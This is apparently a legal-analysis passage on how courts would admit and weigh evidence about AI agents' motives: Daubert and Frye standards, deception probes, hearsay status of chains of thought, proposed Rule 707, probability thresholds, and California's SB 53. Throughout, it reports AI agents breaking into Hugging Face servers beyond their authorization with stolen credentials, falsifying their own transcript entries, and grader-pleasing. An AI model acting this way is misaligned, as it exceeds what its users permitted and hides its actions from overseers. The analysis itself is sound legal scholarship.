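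The Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Under what lawyers call the Daubert test, a judge may consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method, or could test it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether researchers have published it and had it peer reviewed
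- whether standards control how people use it
- whether specialists in the field generally accept it

None of these factors is decisive, and a judge may consider others. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience instead of science. A tire specialist had examined a blown-out tire by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, explaining that experts must be as rigorous in court as they would be in their own profession. A judge would have the same duty when the expert is a researcher skilled in reading what AI agents write.

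Many judges admitted doubtful expert testimony and left the other side to expose its weaknesses. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has therefore stated that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. Daniel Capra, who helped draft the change as reporter to the judiciary's evidence committee, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that it also targets experts who claim more than their methods support. The official note advises judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and advises forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim 100% certainty.

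The threshold for admitting expert evidence is separate from the burden of proof at trial. In a criminal case, the judge needs to find only that the expert's method is more likely than not reliable. The jury then decides whether all the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The rules in California, other states and England

An older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call an expert who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The court refused because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Illinois and several other states still use versions of this test. It makes evidence from new methods harder to admit because judges have less room to accept a method before specialists do.

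California also kept the general acceptance test, which matters because the state sued OpenAI in its own courts in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying voices from printed sound patterns, a new scientific technique must be generally accepted as reliable, and a qualified expert must have used it correctly.

*Kelly* does not apply to all expert opinion. In *People v. Stoll* (1989), California's Supreme Court let a psychologist testify, based on interviews and personality tests, that defendants showed no signs of sexual deviance. The court thought jurors would recognize this as one professional's opinion, not the output of an infallible machine. A researcher's opinion about a model's dispositions, based on long experience with it, might also be exempt from *Kelly*.

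Such an opinion would still have to satisfy *Sargon v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants claimed lost profits of up to about $1 billion, on the theory that it would have become a market leader. The court held that judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or based on unsuitable material or unsupported reasoning. Under this rule, a judge could exclude the opinion of an expert who inferred a lasting disposition from one transcript.

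England has no exact equivalent of Daubert. A party to a civil case needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the court restricts expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. Judges in criminal cases consider reliability factors similar to Daubert's. Because a judge decides almost every civil case without a jury, doubts about an expert's method are more likely to reduce the weight of the evidence than to exclude it.

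### What happened to lie detectors

The case of Edward Scheffer, an airman accused of using methamphetamine, shows how courts have treated later lie detectors. Scheffer wanted to tell a court-martial that he had passed a polygraph test, which looks for signs of lying in a person's pulse, breathing and sweating. Military rules banned all polygraph evidence.

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the military's ban on polygraph evidence 8–1 because scientists did not agree that polygraphs were reliable. Justice Thomas cited estimates of their accuracy that ranged from 87% to little better than a coin toss. He also argued that judging credibility is the jury's job and that jurors might give a polygraph too much weight, but only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. The decision permits a ban without requiring one, and some federal courts still consider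 polygraphs case by case.

In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist charged with fraud over billing codes offered brain scans as evidence that he had believed his billing was proper. A federal appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the jury should not hear this evidence.

Researchers had published tests of the technique, but mostly on volunteers who lied on instruction with little at stake. So nobody knew the error rate for a man facing prison and answering questions about events years earlier. One of Semrau's three scans had indicated deception. The expert could say only that Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. Semrau had also taken the tests without telling the prosecutors, so he had little to lose if he failed.

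### Applying the factors to evidence about an AI

Suppose a claimant in a case like the Hugging Face break-in offers an investigator's reading of the transcripts, an experiment that reruns the model with one condition changed, and the output of a deception probe.

| Daubert factor | Reading transcripts | Rerun experiment | Deception probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Possible, if several people label the same transcripts independently | Other researchers can repeat it if they have the model | Possible on answers already known to be honest or deceptive |
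| Error rate | Usually unknown | Measurable for behavior, less so for motive | Known for some test data, unknown for most real incidents |
| Peer review | More for general methods than for a particular investigation | Varies, but others can check the design | Some published research |
| Standards | No agreed rules for labeling motives | Ordinary experimental controls | No agreed threshold for a flag |
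| General acceptance | Wide use, with well-known doubts about chains of thought | Strong for the basic method | Weak as proof that a particular answer was deceptive |

A judge would probably let an investigator explain how the test worked, what the agents' shorthand meant, and how often they discussed the scorer or admitted that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The federal rules also allow a summary of records that are too long to examine in court, as long as the other side can inspect the originals. The agents' 70,000 messages and files would clearly be long enough.

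The same judge might not let the investigator tell jurors that the agents intended to break in. In 2004, a federal judge hearing lawsuits over the diabetes drug Rezulin refused to let experts testify about the manufacturer's motives, because the judge thought jurors could infer them from the company's documents without help. Jurors can also read an agent's statement that the user had authorized only the target server. But they may not know that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model, so an expert on either side should be able to explain that.

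The investigator's labels would be easier to defend if two people had independently labeled the same sample of transcripts. If they agreed on the main motive 90% of the time, the judge would have some measure of how consistent the labeling was. Agreement would not prove the labels right, because both people might make the same mistake.

Rerun experiments have the best chance of admission. An expert could testify that a model attacked outside systems in 45% of reruns with a message board and 10% without one. When an experiment recreates an event, courts normally require its conditions to match the original ones in the ways that matter, so the expert would need to use the same model with similar instructions and tools. A party could use the results to show that a safer design was available, or to support or undermine an explanation of the model's behavior, such as an innocent mistake.

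A judge would be more likely to exclude an opinion that makes a bigger leap from behavior to motive. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too wide. For example, a drop in attacks after removing the message board would not by itself show that the agents had been eager to please each other, since the cause might be that they could no longer share credentials. The main model in the Hugging Face attack would also be hard to study because OpenAI has encrypted it. Reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol would be good evidence about the roughly 5% of attackers that used it, but a judge might reject conclusions about the rest.

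When the *Daubert* case went back to an appeals court, the judges gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of the lawsuit. This would help a claimant who relied on Højmark and colleagues' work on grader-pleasing, which they published before California sued. The claimant would still have to show that the o3 results apply to the model that caused the harm.

Courts usually don't allow evidence of a person's bad character to prove that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. But the federal rule concerns "a person's character", so it should not exclude evidence that a model broke the rules in other runs, offered to show a lasting disposition. The judge would still want those runs to be similar enough to the disputed one to be informative.

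A judge would probably exclude the probe's output if a party offered it as proof that a particular answer was deceptive. Like the brain scans in *Semrau*, probes have done well on test examples that may not resemble the real event. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who built the Llama probe, did not consider it robust enough to rely on. Under *Kelly*, their assessment would make general acceptance very hard to prove.

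Researchers could improve on the scans by reconstructing the incident, running the same model through it many times, and measuring the probe's errors there, whereas nobody could put Semrau through the disputed billing again. But they would need a way to know, independent of the probe, when the model was being deceptive. If they told it to lie, they would repeat the weakness of the brain-scan studies. Thomas's argument about the jury's role also has less force here because the model is not a witness on the stand whose honesty jurors can judge.

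For now, a probe would be more useful as one of several reasons for an expert's opinion. Experts may rely on inadmissible data if others in their field would reasonably do so. The side that calls the expert may tell the jury about that data only if its value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

### What an expert may say about intent

In a federal criminal trial, an expert may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. If OpenAI were the defendant, this rule would not clearly bar testimony about the motives of its AI agents, but it might if prosecutors asked the court to treat the agents' intent as the company's own.

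*Diaz v. United States* (2024) suggests a way around the problem. Delilah Diaz claimed not to know about the drugs hidden in a car she had driven across the border. The Supreme Court let a government agent testify that most couriers know what they are carrying, because this was not an opinion about Diaz herself. An expert could similarly testify that most AI agents in a sample recognized that Hugging Face was off limits, leaving jurors to decide whether the agent in the case did.

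The rules are looser in civil cases, where an expert may address the central question. But judges usually exclude bare legal conclusions, so an expert should describe what a model did and under what conditions, without stating that it had "intent".

### Whether a chain of thought is hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts normally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as an assertion by a person, so on an ordinary reading an AI's chain of thought is not hearsay.

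The precedents involve much simpler machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border claimed he had been on the Mexican side. The Ninth Circuit held that a Google Earth marker showing where he was arrested was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates. If a person had placed and labeled the marker, the hearsay rule would have applied.

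A chain of thought looks more like human testimony than a dot on a map does. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Bellin worries that no rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rules are poorly suited to AI because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

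Bellin's proposal would probably not exclude the most important parts of a chain of thought. The hearsay rule has an exception for statements of a speaker's present intent, plan or motive. If the exception also covered AI, a jury could read what an agent wrote about its plans just before it attacked. The agent's explanation a week later would generally not qualify, because the exception does not cover a statement of memory offered to prove a past event. That would be a sensible distinction, although an agent can also give a misleading reason at the time of the attack.

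People wrote many of the other documents in such a case, so the usual hearsay rules apply to them. A party that wanted to use the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face break-in to prove what happened would normally have to call the investigators as witnesses. OpenAI's report would be easier to use against OpenAI, because a party cannot object that its own statements are hearsay.

Prosecutors would have to be especially careful with forensic work they commissioned. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not explain an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements if the analyst made them for use in a prosecution. The committee reports that most courts now seem to bar experts from even relying on such statements. A researcher who ran an experiment for prosecutors might therefore have to testify in person.

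### Proving that the records are genuine

A party must also authenticate a record by showing that it is what the party claims. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. An engineer could testify that the logging system produces accurate results, or could usually sign a certificate instead. Even with a certificate, the other side could argue that the information is unreliable.

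The Hugging Face transcripts would need extra care because agents had falsified entries in some of them, but this should not make the rest inadmissible. The claimant could compare suspicious entries with records from Hugging Face's own servers, and an expert could explain which kinds of entry an agent was able to change. A falsified entry would itself be important evidence, since it would show what the agent was trying to hide.

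The committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI) that could make authentication harder. A party challenging an item would first have to offer enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated all or part of it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. The drafters had fake videos and recordings in mind, but the wording also seems to cover a transcript that an AI agent had altered.

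The committee does not think this rule is needed yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported having dealt with a deepfake issue.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the other side produces evidence of a fault. Critics of this presumption point to the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of branch managers based on data from a faulty accounting system. Proof that AI agents had been editing their own transcripts should be enough to rebut the presumption.

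### When an AI has analyzed the logs

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives of the Hugging Face agents, and Anthropic used Claude to search millions of its transcripts. If one of these investigators testified as an expert, Rule 702 would require proof that relying on the AI's analysis was reasonable. But a claimant might try to avoid this requirement by having an office assistant give the transcripts to a model and read the model's conclusions to the jury. Rule 702 might not apply then, because the assistant would not be giving an expert opinion.

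Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, arguing that Rule 702 was already sufficient and that the problem was speculative. According to the law firm Proskauer, the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, warned that the rule could affect routine evidence such as surveillance footage and location data. Others feared that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar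 Association called the rule redundant. By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it for another round of comment. The Standing Committee, which oversees its work, took no action on the rule in June. The revised version covers only AI and would require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the draft note advises courts to usually exclude the result unless validation studies or similar evidence show a low error rate.

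The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group of companies and defense lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider how anyone could challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for any version of the rule more than three years after May 2026.

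Rule 707 would treat an agent's chain of thought differently from another model's analysis of it. An agent's note that it is about to use stolen credentials resembles a diary entry, which takes no expertise to write. A model's conclusion that 60% of the agents mainly wanted access to the scorer resembles expert opinion, so the party offering it would have to prove that the model's labeling was reliable.

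A claimant should be ready to prove this even without a new rule. For example, researchers could have people label a random sample of 300 items without seeing the model's labels. If the model was wrong about 12, its measured error rate would be 4%, and the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 7%. The other side could still object that the people might also be wrong, or that the model was analyzing copies of itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol was for some of the Hugging Face agents.

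An expert who uses AI carelessly may lose the jury's trust. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who used ChatGPT to help write a report. So (2026) reported in November that a judge in Britain has instructed expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI. An investigator who delegated most of the reading to a model should disclose the model's name, its instructions, and how often people checked its work.

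### How jurors might understand an AI's motives

Under Federal Rule 403, a judge may exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The appeals court in *Semrau* relied on both this rule and Rule 702.

Experiments suggest that many people readily attribute a guilty mind to an AI. In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 people a story about an AI system that used a new fertilizer despite a risk of poisoning people. Participants were willing to call the system reckless and blame it, especially when the story gave it more advanced abilities, which also seemed to shift blame to it from its human user.

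In another experiment that year, Stuart and Kneer told 513 people about a human, an organization or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three. When they could say that the robot "knew" about the danger only metaphorically, they generally did not.

Participants in both experiments read short stories individually, without lawyers, cross-examination or group discussion. Both experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day may think about them differently. Still, the results suggest that jurors would need little encouragement to take a phrase like "the agent schemed" literally.

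It is hard to predict which side expert testimony about an AI's motives would help. An account of cunning, independent agents might make jurors angry at the company that released them. It might also lead jurors to blame the agents and excuse the company, as Kneer and Stuart's fertilizer experiment suggests. Jurors could still reason this way even though California's AB 316 bars companies from making that argument.

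Technical evidence may strongly influence jurors. In a 2011 study by David McCabe and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to convict when a brain scan indicated that the defendant was lying than when a polygraph did. The difference disappeared when they read a cross-examination that questioned the scan's validity. A probe's output could be similarly persuasive, which is a reason to require an expert who can answer questions about its errors.

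A judge has better options than excluding all evidence about an AI's motives. The judge could forbid words such as "scheming", require experts to report how often a behavior occurred, and remind jurors that the AI is not on trial. If the case turns on whether a company took reasonable care, the judge could also instruct jurors to consider evidence of the AI's motives only when deciding what the company should have foreseen or prevented.

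## What finding would meet the civil and criminal burdens

Jurors who hear expert evidence about an AI agent's motives must still decide whether it meets the standard of proof. Judges define the standards in words, but researchers have asked judges and jurors to express them as probabilities. Their answers give a rough idea of how strong the evidence would have to be.

### The probabilities people attach to each standard

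*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey, conducted between 2007 and 2012, of 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts. On average, the judges thought a preponderance of the evidence required a probability of 54%, clear and convincing evidence 73%, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt 90%. McCauliff, a law professor who surveyed federal judges for a 1982 article, also got an average of 90% for the criminal standard.

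Jurors' answers vary more. In Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), 69 jurors in Illinois put the criminal standard at 79% on average and the civil one at 73%, so they wanted nearly as much proof to award damages as to convict. In a 1996 study, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the criminal standard at only 61% on average. A small survey of jurors in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) produced averages from 79% to 94%, depending on the wording of the judge's instruction.

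Giving jurors a percentage for each standard of proof might make verdicts more consistent. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, a 1990 review by Dorothy Kagehiro, found that mock jurors given percentages sided with plaintiffs less often under stricter standards, while those given only verbal definitions did not. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019), Pi, Parisi and Luppi urge courts to adopt numbers.

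Courts have mostly refused to express standards of proof as numbers. Judge Richard Posner thought numerical probabilities help gamblers and scientists but were unlikely to help a jury deliberate. In *In re As.H.* (2004), a robbery victim had rated her certainty about a suspect as "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court reversed the finding of guilt, relying partly on Simon and Mahan's survey of judges. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". If courts set an official threshold of 90%, they would also be openly admitting that one in ten people convicted on evidence that only just met it would be innocent.

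The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how to derive a threshold from the harm done by each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that the defendant is guilty or liable, a court should rule against the defendant only if

p / (1 − p) > harm of wrongly ruling against the defendant / harm of wrongly ruling for the defendant.

If wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the probability that the claim is true must be above 50%. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt must be above 90%. A ratio of three gives a threshold of 75%, close to the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence.

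### A worked example

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's only backups, and the customer wants to prove that the deletion was goal-driven, meaning that the agent knowingly chose it as a way to complete its task. The figures in this example are invented. Past incidents suggest that 20% of such deletions are goal-driven. Reviewers read the agent's transcript and conclude that this one was. In incidents with a known cause, reviewers have correctly identified 80% of the goal-driven deletions and wrongly classified 10% of the others as goal-driven.

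Out of 1,000 such incidents, 200 would be goal-driven, and the reviewers would flag 160 of them. They would also flag 80 of the other 800. So 160 of the 240 flagged incidents, or 67%, would really be goal-driven. A quicker way to get this result is to use the likelihood ratio, which is 80% divided by 10%, or 8:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds = 8 × (20/80) = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 equal a probability of 67%. That is enough for a preponderance of the evidence but far too little for a criminal conviction. It is below the 73% that the Illinois jurors wanted in civil cases, so the customer might lose anyway. An expert could make the evidence sound stronger by telling jurors that the reviewers are wrong about only 10% of innocent incidents, which some jurors would take to mean a 90% chance that this incident was goal-driven. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

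Suppose researchers rerun the agent with the files clearly labeled as backups, and it deletes them again. If this test is as accurate as the reviewers and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the result multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 16 to 1. That is a probability of 94%, which is above the judges' average for the criminal standard.

A second team of reviewers reading the same transcript would add much less, because a chain of thought that misled the first team would often mislead the second. Suppose the second team confirms 80% of the first team's correct flags but also 40% of its false alarms. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the probability that a flag is correct from 67% to 80%.

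Lawyers have made serious mistakes by treating related evidence as independent. In a Los Angeles robbery trial, the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of a beard, a mustache, a blonde ponytail and other features of the suspects. The result was a one in 12 million chance that a random couple would match. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968), partly because nobody had reliably measured the frequencies and because features such as beards and mustaches often go together.

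The result also depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Starting probability | One positive test | Two independent tests | Two overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 46% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 94% |

The starting probability matters less when the evidence is stronger. In *State v. Boyd* (1983), a Minnesota paternity case, an expert testified that only one in 1,121 unrelated men would have had the genes to be the child's father. Such a match raises even a 1% starting probability to about 92%. No one has a test of AI motives nearly that strong, so both sides in a lawsuit would have good reason to argue about which earlier incidents are comparable.

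An expert cannot give such a figure if the false-positive rate is unknown. In the example, with a single test, a rate of 2% would make the probability 91%, but a rate of 40% would make it 33%. The probability reaches 50% only if the rate is no higher than 20%. The evidence may still be useful, since jurors rarely know the error rate of an eyewitness either. But an expert who hasn't measured how often the method is wrong is only guessing when they tell jurors that an agent was 90% likely to have acted deliberately.

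### When several things must all be true

An own-intent claim has three parts, namely that nobody instructed the act, that the AI chose it, and that the goal was a lasting disposition from training. If each part is 80% likely and the parts are independent, the probability that all three are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%.

If a claim has three independent parts and each is 75% likely, the whole claim is only 42% likely, so it is probably false even though each part is more likely than not. For the whole claim to be 90% likely, each part would have to be about 97% likely.

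Philosophers call this the conjunction problem. It affects ordinary lawsuits too, because American judges usually tell jurors to decide whether the plaintiff has proved each element, without telling them to multiply the probabilities. The parts of a real claim are rarely independent. An agent that picked locks in many other tasks is more likely to have picked this one on purpose, so evidence of a lasting disposition also supports the claim that it chose the act. The joint probability can never be higher than that of the least probable part. With three parts at 80% each, it could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how closely the parts are connected.

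The lasting disposition is normally the weakest part of the claim, as it was in the Hugging Face case. A claimant who can win without proving it is better off leaving it out. In the example with three independent parts, each 80% likely, leaving one out raises the probability of the whole claim from 51% to 64%.

### The objection to purely statistical proof

A high probability may not be enough if it comes only from statistics. In a standard example, a bus hits a color-blind woman and drives off. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. Few people think she should win against Blue Bus on that figure alone, although 80% is well above 50%. The example is based on *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which Massachusetts' highest court rejected a similar claim.

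One explanation for this reaction is that the 80% figure would be the same whether or not Blue Bus had done anything wrong. Another is that a company gains nothing by driving carefully if courts hold it liable because of its market share. The philosopher Lewis Ross points out that a case can count as purely statistical even if statistics are the only evidence for just one essential element, such as the defendant's state of mind. A customer's case would have this problem if the only evidence of an agent's purpose was that 80% of the model's unauthorized deletions in laboratory tests had been deliberate.

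Some scholars, including Krauss (2022) in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, think courts should accept statistics as a sufficient basis for a verdict. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, and trusting their testimony also depends on generalizations about how reliable people like them are. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match found by searching a database.

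The objection is weaker against an AI company than against Blue Bus. In the Hugging Face case, an investigator might not be able to prove which of hundreds of agents ran a particular command, but OpenAI ran all of them. Mrs. Brown would have had no difficulty proving whose bus it was if Blue Bus had owned every bus in town. And if a customer claims that a model is defectively designed because it deletes protected files too often, the customer has to prove the deletion rate itself.

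The objection still applies when a claim depends on what one agent was trying to do. In that case, laboratory rates should support evidence about the incident itself, such as the agent's logs, its chain of thought, or reruns from the original transcript.

### Comparing whole explanations

Some scholars think that jurors do not, and should not, multiply probabilities. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors make sense of evidence by building stories and choosing the most coherent and complete one. The law professors Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that the side whose account best explains the evidence should win.

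The result could depend on whether the court compares the own-intent claim with each rival account separately or with all of them together. Suppose the claim has three independent parts, each 75% likely, so the whole claim has a probability of 42%. An account in which only one particular part is false, such as one in which the AI chose the act but had no lasting disposition, has a probability of 14%. The own-intent claim is then three times as likely as any single rival of this kind, but less likely than all the rivals combined.

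The rivals should count together if they would all defeat the claim. A company that is not liable for a mistake or for an outsider's command does not need to show which of the two happened. Still, the comparison forces each side to offer a definite account that investigators can test. For a harmful act by an AI, the main rivals are:

- An instruction from a user or developer that asked for the act or plainly included it.
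- Planted instructions, from an outsider or from another agent.
- Confusion, such as mistaking a real company for a simulated one.
- Training to please a grader, so that the agent wanted only a high score.

The same evidence can be strong against one of these rival explanations and useless against another. Suppose an agent copied a database and deleted the record of the copying. This behavior might be eight times as likely if the agent acted on its own intent as if it was confused. But it would be just as likely under a command planted by an outsider to copy the database secretly as under the agent's own intent, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations would be 1.

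A similar problem helped to free Barry George, an Englishman convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. The main evidence was a particle of gunshot residue in his coat pocket. He won his appeal in 2007 after an expert estimated that the particle was no more likely to be there if he had fired the gun than if he had not.

Training an AI system to please a grader is compatible with intent. It may even support the claim that the system acted on its own intent, because an interest in scores can be a lasting disposition. Such training counts only against the claim that the system wanted to hurt someone or escape human control.

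A civil claimant must show that their account is more likely than all the innocent explanations combined, while prosecutors in a criminal case must rule out every reasonable innocent explanation. In *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, the legal scholar Lawrence Solan argues that the usual instructions on reasonable doubt make jurors focus on whether the defendant can offer an alternative, which in effect shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. He thinks clear and convincing evidence may be harder to provide in practice than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, although judges assign it a lower probability. An AI company could offer alternatives much more easily than most defendants because it has the logs, the model and the researchers.

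### What a finding of misalignment would do in a civil case

A convincing finding of misalignment would affect different claims very differently. It would not fully establish that the system acted on its own intent, because misalignment can arise without a lasting disposition.

| Claim | Role of the AI's intent | Usual standard | Whom the finding helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Evidence, often irrelevant | Preponderance | The claimant if the company should have foreseen the behavior, otherwise the defendant |
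| Design defect | Evidence, often irrelevant | Preponderance | Usually the claimant |
| Intentional tort | An element only if the court attributes it to the company | Preponderance | The claimant if the court does so, otherwise usually the defendant |
| Punitive damages | Evidence | Often clear and convincing | The claimant if senior managers knew of the danger, otherwise the defendant |
| Crime by a company or its staff | Evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually the defendant, unless recklessness is enough and staff knew of the danger |

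In a negligence case, the most important fact about a finding of misalignment is when the developer learned of it. Warnings before the accident help the customer, whereas a developer that saw no sign until afterward can argue that nobody could have expected the accident. In an interview reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

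The finding can also help one defendant at another's expense. A hosting company that used the agent would want to prove that the tendency came from training, which would shift blame to the developer. The developer would prefer to show that the hosting company's instructions were badly written. Both might therefore pay for experts on the AI's motives even if the customer does not need one.

Evidence that an agent mistook backups for temporary files defeats a claim that it deleted them on its own intent. It does not defeat a design defect claim, because an agent that regularly makes this mistake may be just as defective as one that deletes backups knowingly. Proof that the behavior appeared only under one customer's unusual instructions would help the company.

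Intentional torts are the civil claims in which an AI's purpose could matter most. On the traditional view, the claimant must prove that a person or company had the required intent, and evidence that an agent came up with a break-in on its own makes that harder to prove. If a court accepted Gervais and Nay's theory, the agent's purpose could satisfy the intent element, and the 67% in the worked example would meet the civil burden.

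The claimant would not then need to prove a lasting disposition, and would not always need to prove that the agent knew it lacked permission. In an ordinary case of trespass to equipment, a person who deliberately uses the equipment is generally liable even if they sincerely believe the owner has agreed. By analogy, an agent might have the necessary intent if it deliberately entered a real company's server, believing the server was part of an exercise. In fraud, however, an honest mistake about the facts normally defeats the claim.

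### Punitive damages

Punitive damages depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. Under California law, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety, so the claimant does not have to show that anyone wanted the harm. Colorado requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt for punitive damages.

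An AI agent's own malice would probably not be enough to get punitive damages from a California company. For an employee's conduct, a claimant must show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrong, approved it, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. An AI system holds none of those positions. If a claimant were 94% likely to be right about the AI agent's purpose but only 60% likely to be right about what the company's leaders knew, the claim would fall short of the judges' average of 73%.

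Better evidence would resemble that in *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford's management had known the design was dangerous and had decided against inexpensive fixes. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a report to senior managers that a model was breaking out of its test environment, followed by a decision to continue in order to save time.

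Claimants are already making allegations that do not depend on what the model intended. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the chatbot model GPT-4o, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman overruled the safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week.

A company could defend itself with an own-intent claim by arguing that it neither wanted nor expected what the model did. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court told judges reviewing punitive damages to consider, among other things, whether the harm came from deliberate malice or "mere accident". A break-in that an AI agent planned carefully could still be an accident from the company's point of view. The argument would fail if managers had seen the same behavior before and ignored it.

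### Criminal charges against a company or its staff

Under existing law, proving an AI's purpose to near-certainty would not be enough to convict a company, because the prosecution must prove that a human being had a guilty mind. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an AI agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

An AI's own intent would more often be evidence for the defense than for the prosecution. Suppose prosecutors accuse a manager of telling an AI agent to break into a rival's network, and the evidence leaves a 25% chance that the agent thought of it alone. The manager should be acquitted, although the same evidence could be enough to hold the manager liable in a civil suit. California's ban on blaming the AI, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, would probably not prevent this defense in a criminal case, because it refers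 to harm to a "plaintiff", the party who brings a civil suit.

A finding of misalignment could help prosecutors if the crime requires only recklessness. If staff had read the finding before the incident, it could be strong evidence that they knew of the danger. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, though the main hacking law still requires intentional access.

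## What regulators and attorneys general have to show

Regulators and state attorneys general often do not have to prove that a person or an AI system had a guilty mind. They can demand an AI company's records, require it to report an incident, or ask a judge to order changes, based on what happened and what might happen next.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As enacted in 2025, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

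Two kinds of critical safety incident bear on an AI's own conduct:

- Loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this, for example, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or by evading its developer's control.

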